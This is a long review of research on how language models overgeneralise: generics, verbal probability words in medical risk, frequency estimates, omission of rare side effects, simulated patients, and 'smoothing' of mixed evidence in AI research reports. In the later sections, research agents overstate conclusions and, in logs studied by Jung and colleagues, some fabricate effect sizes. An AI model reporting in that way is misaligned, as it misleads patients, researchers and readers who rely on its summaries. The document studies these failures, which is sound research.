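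Earlier language models made a similar mistake. Allaway and colleagues (2024), like Ralethe and Buys (2022), found that models overgeneralised from generics to universal statements and had difficulty with exceptions. A model that treats "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" has no consistent way to deal with penguins. Leidinger and colleagues (2024) found that models could respond to exceptions much as people do, by keeping the general rule despite them. But the models' judgments often shifted when the researchers added irrelevant examples, or even examples that supported the rule.

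Abassy and colleagues also looked for a universal reading without asking the models any questions. They put "All", "Most" or "Some" in front of each generic, or left it unchanged, and recorded which version made the rest of the sentence most predictable to each of the six small models. "All" did so most often in every model, for 37% to 71% of the original study's sentences and 30% to 42% of the naturally occurring ones. The unchanged generic did so for only 2% to 24%.

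However, in nearly every case, "All" fitted the generics about the most common properties and "Some" fitted those about the rarest. These models therefore seem to retain some information about prevalence even when a sentence has no quantifier. The measure also reflects how often people write such sentences, so a preference for "All" doesn't prove that a model would infer that every member of the group has the property.

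### How widely a finding applies

Peters and colleagues examined the second step with real scientific findings in their survey comparing people with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They surveyed 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and collected 50 sets of answers from each chatbot.

Each participant rated 18 conclusions. Six were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six contained a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". The researchers varied which findings appeared in which wording. Participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", as well as how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

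The table compares each group's ratings of how widely the findings applied with laypeople's ratings. A minus sign means the group rated the findings as applying less widely than laypeople did.

| Group | Generic | Past tense | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.32 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
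| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.53 |

Only the averages come directly from the paper. The first three columns are estimates calculated from those averages and the groups' different reactions to changes in wording. The paper's main results table presents the averages as the gaps for generics alone, which can't be right if the groups reacted differently, as the same table shows. The estimates suggest that psychologists and laypeople read generics in much the same way and disagree mainly about past-tense sentences.

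By similar arithmetic, changing a generic to the past tense lowered laypeople's ratings by about a quarter of a point and psychologists' by about three quarters of a point, while the chatbots' ratings hardly changed. The paper describes the chatbots as raising their ratings for the past tense, but they did so only relative to laypeople, whose ratings fell.

Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may do less to prevent overgeneralisation than many people assume, but their results give writers little reason to avoid it. Across all groups, past-tense sentences scored 0.05 points higher for credibility than generics, while hedged sentences scored 0.14 points lower.

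The chatbots differed most from people on credibility. Compared with laypeople's ratings, ChatGPT-5's were 1.05 points higher and DeepSeek's were 0.69 points higher, while those of psychologists and biomedical researchers were slightly more than 0.2 points lower. Both chatbots' ratings of how likely they were to share or use a finding were also about half a point higher than laypeople's, though it is unclear what these ratings mean, since a chatbot has no occasion to share anything.

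A chatbot can rate a finding as widely applicable without misreading the sentence. The prompt told the chatbots to give the answer "you yourself think is the right response", and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by referring to related research. A model trained on many studies of statins has good reason to rate a finding about them as widely applicable, whatever the tense of the sentence. This might explain why the wording made so little difference. It can't fully explain the gap with experts, because biomedical researchers also know about statins and still gave lower ratings.

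### From ratings to writing

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write too many generics because they overrate how credible generics are. Their survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, since it didn't ask the chatbots to summarise anything, and some of its results give a reason for doubt. When asked for the best wording, DeepSeek chose "This study suggests" 56% of the time, the past tense 40% and the generic only 4%. Yet it had rated findings as applying more widely than any other group did. In Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier study, an older version of DeepSeek also broadened many of the conclusions it summarised. The wording a model recommends may therefore be a poor guide to the wording it uses.

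Ratings can also reflect things other than how a model understands a sentence. In Abassy and colleagues' study, five of the six small models rejected "Knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. The researchers suggest that safety training may make models reluctant to endorse statements about harm. All twelve models agreed with people that most engineers are male, but they rated "Engineers are male" as inaccurate, perhaps because the sentence is a stereotype. A model might be cautious about such sentences but much less careful with a claim about a drug.

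The probability a model assigns to the words of a generic is a measure closer to writing than the ratings it gives when asked. For the six small models, these probabilities correlated with people's acceptability ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the models' own written ratings. A model can therefore give ratings fairly close to people's while the probabilities that drive its writing follow a different pattern. The probabilities also depend on how common and how long the words are, so the lower correlations don't show that the models write badly.

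Neither study gave the models a source, so neither could test whether they claim more than a source supports. A direct test would give a model passages stating that 5%, 30% or 90% of a group has some property, and ask it to summarise them. Researchers could vary how distinctive and how dangerous the property is to see which rare properties the model turns into general statements. They could then show the summaries to readers and ask what percentage of the group has the property, which would measure both steps of the inflation in one experiment.

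## Medical risk: what models mean by rare and common

Side-effect leaflets attach a frequency word to each risk, which avoids bare generics such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, defines a "very common" side effect as one that affects at least 1 in 10 people. "Common" means from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, and "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000.

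Most patients read the words differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that laypeople took "rare" to mean about 10% on average and "common" about 59%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so some people's estimates for "rare" were higher than other people's for "common".

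Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested how four models from 2024 would answer a patient who asks what a word like "rare" means. In March 2025, they asked about ten such words, varying how severe the medical condition was and whether the question sounded anxious. In the first experiment, they sent each model 800 questions phrased as a patient might ask them. In the second, they added an instruction to answer with a single percentage.

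The table compares the models' percentages for four of the words with the European ranges and the lay averages. The models' figures come from calmly worded questions about mild conditions.

| Word | European range | Laypeople | Average of models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6% (Grok 2.0), 6.0% (Gemini 2.0) |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% (Grok 2.0), 15.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
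| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 65.5% (Gemini 2.0) |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 80.0% (Grok 2.0) |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to laypeople than to the European definitions. For "rare", this holds if you compare ratios, since 4.2% is 42 times the top of the European range but a little under half the lay average. It doesn't hold for Claude's 16.5% for "common", which is much nearer to the European limit of 10% than to the lay average of 59%.

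A more anxious tone from the patient or a more severe condition also changed the percentage significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

### Answers without numbers

In the first experiment, three of the four models usually gave no number at all. The table shows the share of answers without one.

| Model | All questions | Severe conditions | Anxious questions |
|---|---|---|---|
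| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

If half of the questions were anxious, as the margins of error suggest, Claude left out the number in about 19% of its answers to calm questions and 43% of its answers to anxious ones. Its answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer.

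Jackson and colleagues treat the missing numbers as a failing because patients tend to want them. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or alongside words. But "rare" has no single correct percentage. Vanderbilt Health, which announced the study in January 2026, notes that the US National Institutes of Health use the word for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans (about 1 in 1,650). A good answer would give the official range and ask where the patient had read the word. An answer with no number is less useful, but it may do less harm than one with a wrong number.

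The missing numbers also limit what we can conclude from the 4.2%. ChatGPT-4o gave a number in only 6.5% of its answers when it was free to leave one out, so few of its users would have seen its estimate for "rare". The second experiment's instruction also did not allow a range, although the European definition is a range.

The tone of a question still affects newer models' answers. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a 2026 comparison, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about brain aneurysms that had not burst. Gemini opened with its recommendation in 30% of answers to patients who feared the treatment, but in 4.5% of answers to patients who feared a rupture. The comparison did not count how often answers left out numbers.

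### Overstating and understating the same risk

Suppose a European leaflet lists a side effect as rare and a model tells the patient that this means 4.2%. The true risk is between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the model has overstated it by a factor of between

$$\frac{4.2}{0.1} = 42 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4.2}{0.01} = 420$$

The same calculation gives a factor of 12 to 118 for "uncommon" and 3.6 to 36 for "common". Vanderbilt Health describes the models' "rare" as "up to 4%", but the models gave single estimates, not upper limits.

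A model can also make a common risk sound rare. Suppose a trial finds a side effect in 4.2% of patients and a model summarises this as "rare". A doctor who knows the European definitions would take the risk to be 0.1% at most, while a layperson who takes "rare" to mean 10% would overestimate it.

| True risk | What happens | Reader's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A layperson reads "rare" in a leaflet | 10% | 100 times too high |
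| 0.1% | A model converts the leaflet's "rare" into a number | 4.2% | 42 times too high |
| 4.2% | A model writes "rare" and a layperson reads it | 10% | 2.4 times too high |
| 4.2% | A model writes "rare" and a doctor applies the European definition | 0.1% or less | At least 42 times too low |

The models therefore use a different scale from the leaflets, which isn't the same as habitually exaggerating or downplaying risks. The first two rows show that a patient could be better off with the model's number than with their own guess, even though both are far too high.

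The last two rows assume that models choose words the same way they interpret them, so that a model that reads "rare" as 4%, for example, would also call a 4% risk "rare". Jackson and colleagues didn't test this, because they only asked models to turn words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested both directions with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. Most models' answers were consistent, though a few did no better than chance. This makes the assumption plausible, but each model received only 30 numbers, of which one or two would typically be 4 or lower, so the test reveals little about words for small risks.

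Petridis and colleagues separately tested eleven set words, which did not include "rare" or "common", and found that models gave higher percentages than people for nearly all of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Jackson and colleagues found the reverse for the same word, which models put at 30% on average and laypeople at 43%. A simple correction, such as halving every number a model gives, would therefore not work.

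Models also use such words about their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people attach to 115 expressions of certainty and used them to predict which of a model's answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. The researchers got better predictions from values fitted to each model's record of right and wrong answers. A model's "likely" can therefore be informative even if it doesn't mean what a person would mean by it.

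### Why text over-represents the unusual

A model could also be wrong about how common something is, whatever words it uses. One reason to expect this is reporting bias, people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, note that most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Medical writing probably has a similar slant, since doctors publish case reports about strange reactions to a drug and seldom about ordinary headaches.

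Early language models reproduced this bias. Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 everyday objects came in each of eleven colours, then tested models such as GPT-2. For objects with one typical colour, the best version of each type of model named it 34% to 43% of the time. Choosing the colour word that appeared most often before the object's name in books was correct 44% of the time.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM named the typical colour of such objects 82% and 81% of the time. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the word counts. As one explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of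 words such as "most", which writers may not attach to unusual colours. A model could then learn from relatively few sentences that most bananas are yellow.

Colour may be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models trained on images and captions, points out that black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can apply what it learns from one object to another. A model can't do the same with "before", because the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam.

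There is also evidence that models still confuse how often people write about something with how well known it is. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often various names appeared in the public training text of the model OLMo. These counts largely explained OLMo's popularity judgments, particularly where evidence of real popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, was weak. A rare drug reaction with many published case reports would be a good test of whether the same happens in medicine.

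### Asking models for real frequencies

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested language models on statistics about the US population. They built 169 tasks from ten national datasets on subjects such as health, drug use and income. In a simple task, the model estimates how likely a person of a given age is to have used marijuana. Harder tasks combine two to five characteristics, as a patient might when asking about the risk of diabetes for a 45-year-old woman who is overweight and doesn't smoke.

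Their score, S, compares the model's error with that of a crude baseline:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\; 0\right)$$

Here D is the total gap between the estimated and the real percentages. For the harder tasks, which all have yes-or-no answers, the baseline is the better of two strategies: always answering 50%, or always answering 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer the overall average. If 10% of a group has diabetes, answering 0% is wrong by 10 percentage points, so a model that answers 15% scores 50, and one that answers 20% scores 0.

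When the researchers asked directly for probabilities, the best models averaged 41 on the simple tasks and 33 on the harder ones. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but still scored poorly. On the harder tasks that these two attempted, a model that gave the true overall average for every group would have scored 46. Web access didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

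The scores show that these models' estimates poorly reflected how risks differ between groups, but not whether models overestimate the likelihood of very rare events. The models chose from bands five percentage points wide, and the researchers used the midpoint of each band. Estimates of 0.05% and 4% would both fall in the lowest band and count as 2.5%, which hides the kind of confusion that Jackson and colleagues found.

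*OpenEstimate* (2025) let models express uncertainty by giving a spread of possible values for each of 178 real statistics. The leading models of the time often did no better than an estimate based on a handful of cases drawn from the population, and sometimes did worse.

Models look better when the standard is what people believe. Abassy and colleagues compared people's ratings of how common properties are, such as laying eggs among ducks, with ratings averaged over groups of models, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. But people can be wrong about frequencies, and the correlation can be high even if every model estimate is too high.

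### Leaving out rare cases

In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found that models mentioned rare side effects too seldom, the opposite of what we would expect if models generally took rare things to be typical. They gave seven models the profiles of 21 patients and asked for the side effects of each patient's radiotherapy. They compared the answers with a list that specialists had compiled from the consent forms of two medical centres. The table shows the share of the listed side effects that each model named.

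| Model | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 32% | 21% | 20% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 75% | 37% | 23% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 57% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68% | 56% | 48% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63% | 63% | 53% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 70% | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5.3 | 82% | 83% | 57% | 72% |

The five small models missed most of the extremely rare effects. OpenAI's two models did much better on these but still missed about half of the rare effects. Many models left out pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. A patient who reads an incomplete list may assume that anything missing from it is not a risk.

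These averages include prompts in which the models could see the specialists' full list and only had to choose from it. GPT-5.3 named 87% of all the side effects with the list and 60% without it. Asking for 20 to 30 side effects without providing the list left the share that GPT-5.3 found almost unchanged, while the share of its suggestions that were correct fell from 79% to 58%.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diagnosis. Language models were most likely to rank the correct disease first when it affected between 1 and 9 people in 100,000, and their accuracy fell almost to zero for the rarest diseases. A search tool that matched patients' symptoms to diseases did about equally well at every level of rarity, so the case descriptions must have contained information that the models failed to use. When symptoms fit several diseases, favouring the more common ones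 is often sensible, but it always gives the wrong diagnosis when the patient has the rarest.

### Simulated patients who match no real population

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) found that models can exaggerate an uncommon condition and leave out the rarest cases in the same test. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, answered mental-health questionnaires as if they were people from 120 demographic groups. The instructions told them to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. Each model gave 30 answers per group in each of two prompt styles, for a total of 28,800 simulated patients.

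One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-8, measures depression on a scale from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for considering treatment. Keough compared the simulated scores with those from a large US health survey. The comparison covers 14,400 simulated patients and excludes the simulated transgender patients, for whom the survey has no figures.

| PHQ-8 score | Real adults | Simulated patients |
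|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more (part of the row above) | 0.6% | 0% |

If the simulated patients had matched the survey, about 86 would have scored 20 or more. Individually, the simulated patients looked convincing. Of those with elevated scores, 97.3% met the diagnostic rule that depression must involve either low mood or loss of interest.

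The method may explain why severe cases were missing. Each model answered repeatedly from the same short description, so it may have described a typical member of the group every time, even if it could accurately estimate how many members were severely ill. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the simulated scores vary as much as real ones.

This can't explain why the typical simulated patient was so unwell. The most common score was 0 among real adults and 8 among the simulated patients. Part of that gap may be reasonable, because people who fill in such a questionnaire are often seeking help. Keough estimates that about half of the excess in the average score would remain if the simulated patients were compared with patients visiting a family doctor. So mild symptoms, which about one adult in seven reports, were typical of the patients these models simulated. A clinic that used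 such patients to plan a screening service would expect more than twice as many people to need follow-up as the survey implies, and would see no severe cases among the simulated patients.

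## Research reports from many sources: mixed evidence turned into firm conclusions

A chatbot that writes a research report may have to combine dozens of documents, and these often disagree. Deep research systems, such as Google's Gemini Deep Research, search the web and write long reports with citations. Such a report can describe every source correctly and still mislead, because its conclusion can be firmer than the sources together allow. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. They count a claim as smoothed if it meets three conditions:

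- It is a conclusion from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of that evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

Suppose a report cites four trials of the invented drug. In two of them, people who took the drug had more headaches than people who took a placebo. In the third, only people on the highest dose did, and the fourth found no difference. The conclusion "The drug causes headaches" would meet all three conditions, because it is based on four trials, two of them support it outright, and it leaves out both the role of the dose and the trial that found no difference.

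Smoothing can happen even when every source is sound. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different failure, in which research agents adopted a false conclusion from a misleading document.

### Why citation checks miss smoothing

A typical citation check takes one statement and looks for a source that supports it. "The drug causes headaches" passes once the checker reads the first trial. If one supporting source is enough, the statement still passes when the report also cites the other three trials.

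*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a check of this kind to audit public search and research tools in August 2025. It counted a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supported it. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported. But it gave only one side on 55% of the debate questions, and the other deep research modes did so on 63% to 95%. The test for one-sidedness was lenient, since an answer needed just one statement for each side to pass. However, the questions were leading. For example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" invites a one-sided answer.

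The audit also suggests that a cautious tone does not guarantee balance. Copilot's Think Deeper mode had the highest rate of one-sided answers, at 95%, but none of those answers received the top rating for confident wording.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim against every document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. They also calculate how lopsided the disagreement is:

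$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}$$

In the drug example, three trials count as supporting the claim, because partial support is enough, and one contradicts it, so the claim is in conflict with a ratio of 0.25. ConflictScore reflects the trial that found no difference, but not the claim's failure to mention dose, because a trial that supports the claim only at the highest dose counts the same as one that supports it fully.

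Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contentious topics and asked for short reports. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement changed these rates by less than two percentage points, and in one case made them worse. This may be partly because of how conflict was measured. If a balanced report states that one study found an effect and another found none, each half can count as a separate claim in conflict.

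Readers can't easily do the check themselves either. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents leave no usable record of how they weighed conflicting evidence.

### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues built a method called SmoothScore to measure how far a report's conclusion departs from the documents it cites. Their main example comes from a question about which of two ways to build AI models for both text and images looks more promising, and why. One turns images into tokens, which a model can predict one after another, like words. The other, diffusion, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, as Stable Diffusion does.

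First, a language model, GPT-5-mini, copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges and limits beside them. Without its hedge, a conclusion would look firmer than the report made it. One report, written by Luna 5.6, an OpenAI model with web search, concluded that image tokens appear more promising than an architecture centred on Stable Diffusion for building a single general-purpose model.

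Two agents then search the full text of every document the report cites. The support agent collects passages that back the conclusion, and the skeptic agent collects passages that contradict or limit it. The same paper can contain both kinds of passage. For example, the paper on Emu3, a token-based model, reports that it beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, when people judged the images. But a table in that paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on an automated test called GenEval.

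Next, GPT-5-mini identifies which aspects of the conclusion the documents discuss. Here, these include the two approaches' performance and efficiency, and how well each fits the way language models scale up. It groups passages by aspect, whichever side they support. Both Emu3 results go under performance and efficiency, where the judge can compare them directly.

Finally, a stronger model, GPT-5, decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. That change determines the score.

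| Score | Smallest repair needed | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The whole conclusion |
| 2 | Add a caveat | The conclusion, nearly unchanged |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or confidence | The general direction |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or present the evidence as mixed | A recognisable part |
| 5 | Replace it | Nothing central |

The image-token conclusion scored 4. In GPT-5's assessment, tokens are a viable and fast-improving approach, but several of the cited studies found that diffusion or hybrid models scaled better or needed less computing power. The score is debatable because the question required a choice and the report's wording was only that tokens "appear" more promising. However, the conclusion ranks one approach above the other, so good results for the other are direct evidence against it.

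The score doesn't depend on which agent finds more passages. For another claim, that a form of reinforcement learning will become a mainstream part of training reasoning models, the agents found 61 supporting passages and 77 opposing ones. The claim still scored only 2, because the objections were mostly about where the method works, and the claim was not that it works everywhere.

SmoothScore uses only the documents a report cites, so a system that cited only studies supporting its conclusion could score well while misrepresenting the field.

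### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues used 125 open-ended questions from four datasets. They took all 65 from ResearcherBench, which covers current AI research, and all 25 expert-written questions from ScholarQA-CS2. From the other two datasets, they kept only questions that require combining many sources and have no single right answer. The seven systems were four models with web search (OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5), Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. The systems' 868 reports yielded 5,674 conclusions.

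The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, which the paper calls materially smoothed. The last column shows the share of ResearcherBench conclusions that scored 4 or 5.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | 4 or 5 (ResearcherBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Luna 5.6 | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
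| Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12% |
| Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 35% |

These are shares of a report's main conclusions, not of all its sentences. Most of the smoothed conclusions scored 3, which means they pointed in a defensible direction but lacked an important qualification. Gemini stands out because about a third of its conclusions on ResearcherBench needed more drastic correction.

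Gemini also cited about 39 documents per ResearcherBench report, compared with 9 or 10 for Luna and Sol, so the skeptic agent had more material in which to find objections. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because within each system, reports that cited more documents scored hardly any worse on average (a correlation of 0.03). QUEST also cited about as many documents as Sol but had twice Sol's share of smoothed conclusions.

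The wording of the question also seemed to affect the amount of smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more of it when a question asked which of two approaches was better, since a system that has to justify a choice may drop the points against it. They also noticed more when a question asked for a topic overview, which encourages a system to generalise from one finding to the whole field.

### Three patterns

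Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns, though they don't report how common each one is.

Unsupported composition occurs when a system joins separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report recommended three ways to make large AI models run faster: discarding redundant input, sending each piece of input to a specialised part of the model, and stopping the calculation early when possible. It concluded that using all three "ensures" that very large models won't slow down in proportion to their size. The cited studies showed that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none tested all three together. Each technique also adds some computation, which could cancel part of the savings. This claim scored 3.

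Scope expansion is overgeneralisation from a particular experiment. One claim, which scored 4, was that models based on self-attention (a technique for relating the parts of an input to one another) need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). In the cited evidence, some image models of this type performed well with less training in particular comparisons. But such models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals, and they can overfit more when data is scarce.

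Premature closure is the use of final-sounding language for an open question. One report did this when describing federated distillation, in which institutions such as hospitals train models on their own data and share what the models have learned instead of the records. It stated that this method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of data differing between institutions while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited evidence, the method only reduces the data problem and the privacy risk. Performance still falls as the data become more different, and attackers may still be able to extract private information. The report's claim scored 5. The image-token conclusion is a milder example.

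Scope expansion and premature closure also occur in summaries of a single paper, as when a chatbot reports a medical finding without saying which patients were studied or how uncertain the result was. Unsupported composition is most specific to research reports, because it can occur even when the system states each finding with its limits.

### Whether the systems read what they cite

One possible cause of smoothing is that a system never receives the qualifications in its sources. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited (95 of 496), and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. It worked mainly from search-result extracts, typically under 600 characters. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages (34 of 1,458), but that figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic encrypts the page content in its search results, so Sonnet may have received more of each page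 than the researchers could tell.

Systems that open more of the pages they cite don't reliably smooth less. On ResearcherBench, QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages and Opus 5.5 opened 1%, yet their shares of smoothed conclusions were similar, at 55% and 51%. The 74% may overstate how much QUEST read, because when it visits a page, another model reads the page and returns only extracts relevant to QUEST's stated goal. This could filter out inconvenient findings.

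Singha Roy and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Luna and Sonnet on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some versions, they turned off web search and gave each model the full text of the documents its original report had cited. In some, they added instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language. These instructions were more specific than the accuracy prompt that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

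| Version | Luna 5.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combined reduction was larger than the two separate reductions added together. This makes sense because a model can't include the conditions of an experiment if the search extract doesn't mention them, and even when the extract mentions them, the model may leave them out unless someone asks for them.

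Pointing a model to the relevant evidence also helped it revise a finished report. When Luna and Sonnet revised their reports using the passages SmoothScore had collected, their scores on ResearcherBench's expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Their scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points when they used the full documents, and by about 1 point or less when they had no new material. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them cover more of the criteria. On a multiple-choice test, Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of its claims were in conflict. The model then corrected 74% of the affected answers that had been wrong and changed only 3% of the right ones to wrong answers.

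### What unread documents leave unexplained

Providing full documents alone reduced the share of smoothed conclusions from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet, so most of the smoothing remained even when the models had the evidence in front of them. With the instructions added, an eighth of Luna's conclusions and a quarter of Sonnet's were still smoothed. The experiment doesn't show why smoothing persisted, or why Sonnet smoothed about twice as often as Luna in every version. Sonnet had more to read because it had cited more documents, but the researchers didn't test whether this made the task harder. They also didn't test Gemini, which smoothed the most and whose browsing they couldn't observe.

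Research suggests that combining documents introduces errors into reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open systems that divide the work among several agents. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had lost essential context. When an agent summarised all the documents from a search, 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake, as did 71% of those in research notes that merged several documents. These mistakes include missing citations, but 79% of the mistakes in the notes were statements that the agent's own material didn't fully support.

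Weaker models could account for some of this, because AI-Q uses a small model to write its notes, but they don't seem to account for all of it. In another system, MS-Agent, the weakest model summarised single documents and made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, while a stronger model that wrote chapters from the collected notes made mistakes in 62%. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's final writer the original extracts instead of the merged notes, the share of statements supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%.

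In medicine, such conclusions can be checked against Cochrane reviews, in which experts find and assess the studies on a medical question and state how certain the evidence is. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same questions, blocked access to the reviews, and compared the agents' conclusions with the experts'. The best model in their September 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol, covered 45% of the experts' points. Its overall score, which combines coverage and correctness, was 0.41, compared with 0.95 for the experts' own conclusions under the same procedure.

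Jung and colleagues also studied 20 logs of agents at work. Eighteen showed failures in combining evidence, such as overstating the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain", and only 6 showed failures in finding or choosing sources. Not all of the failures in combining evidence were smoothing, since some agents fabricated effect sizes. But the logs suggest that better searching would leave much of the problem in place, as does a test of OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. OpenEvidence could consult the reviews freely, yet about half of its conclusions contradicted the relevant review on at least one point.

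### Comparing the scores with human judgments

SmoothScore reports that two of its three authors scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first annotator almost as often (56% exactly and 93% within one point). However, the first annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. Apparently, it is hard to tell a missing caveat from a missing qualification.

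The sample covered three of the seven systems. The table shows average scores from the first annotator, GPT-5, and two other models the researchers tried as judges.

| Scored by | Luna 5.6 | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
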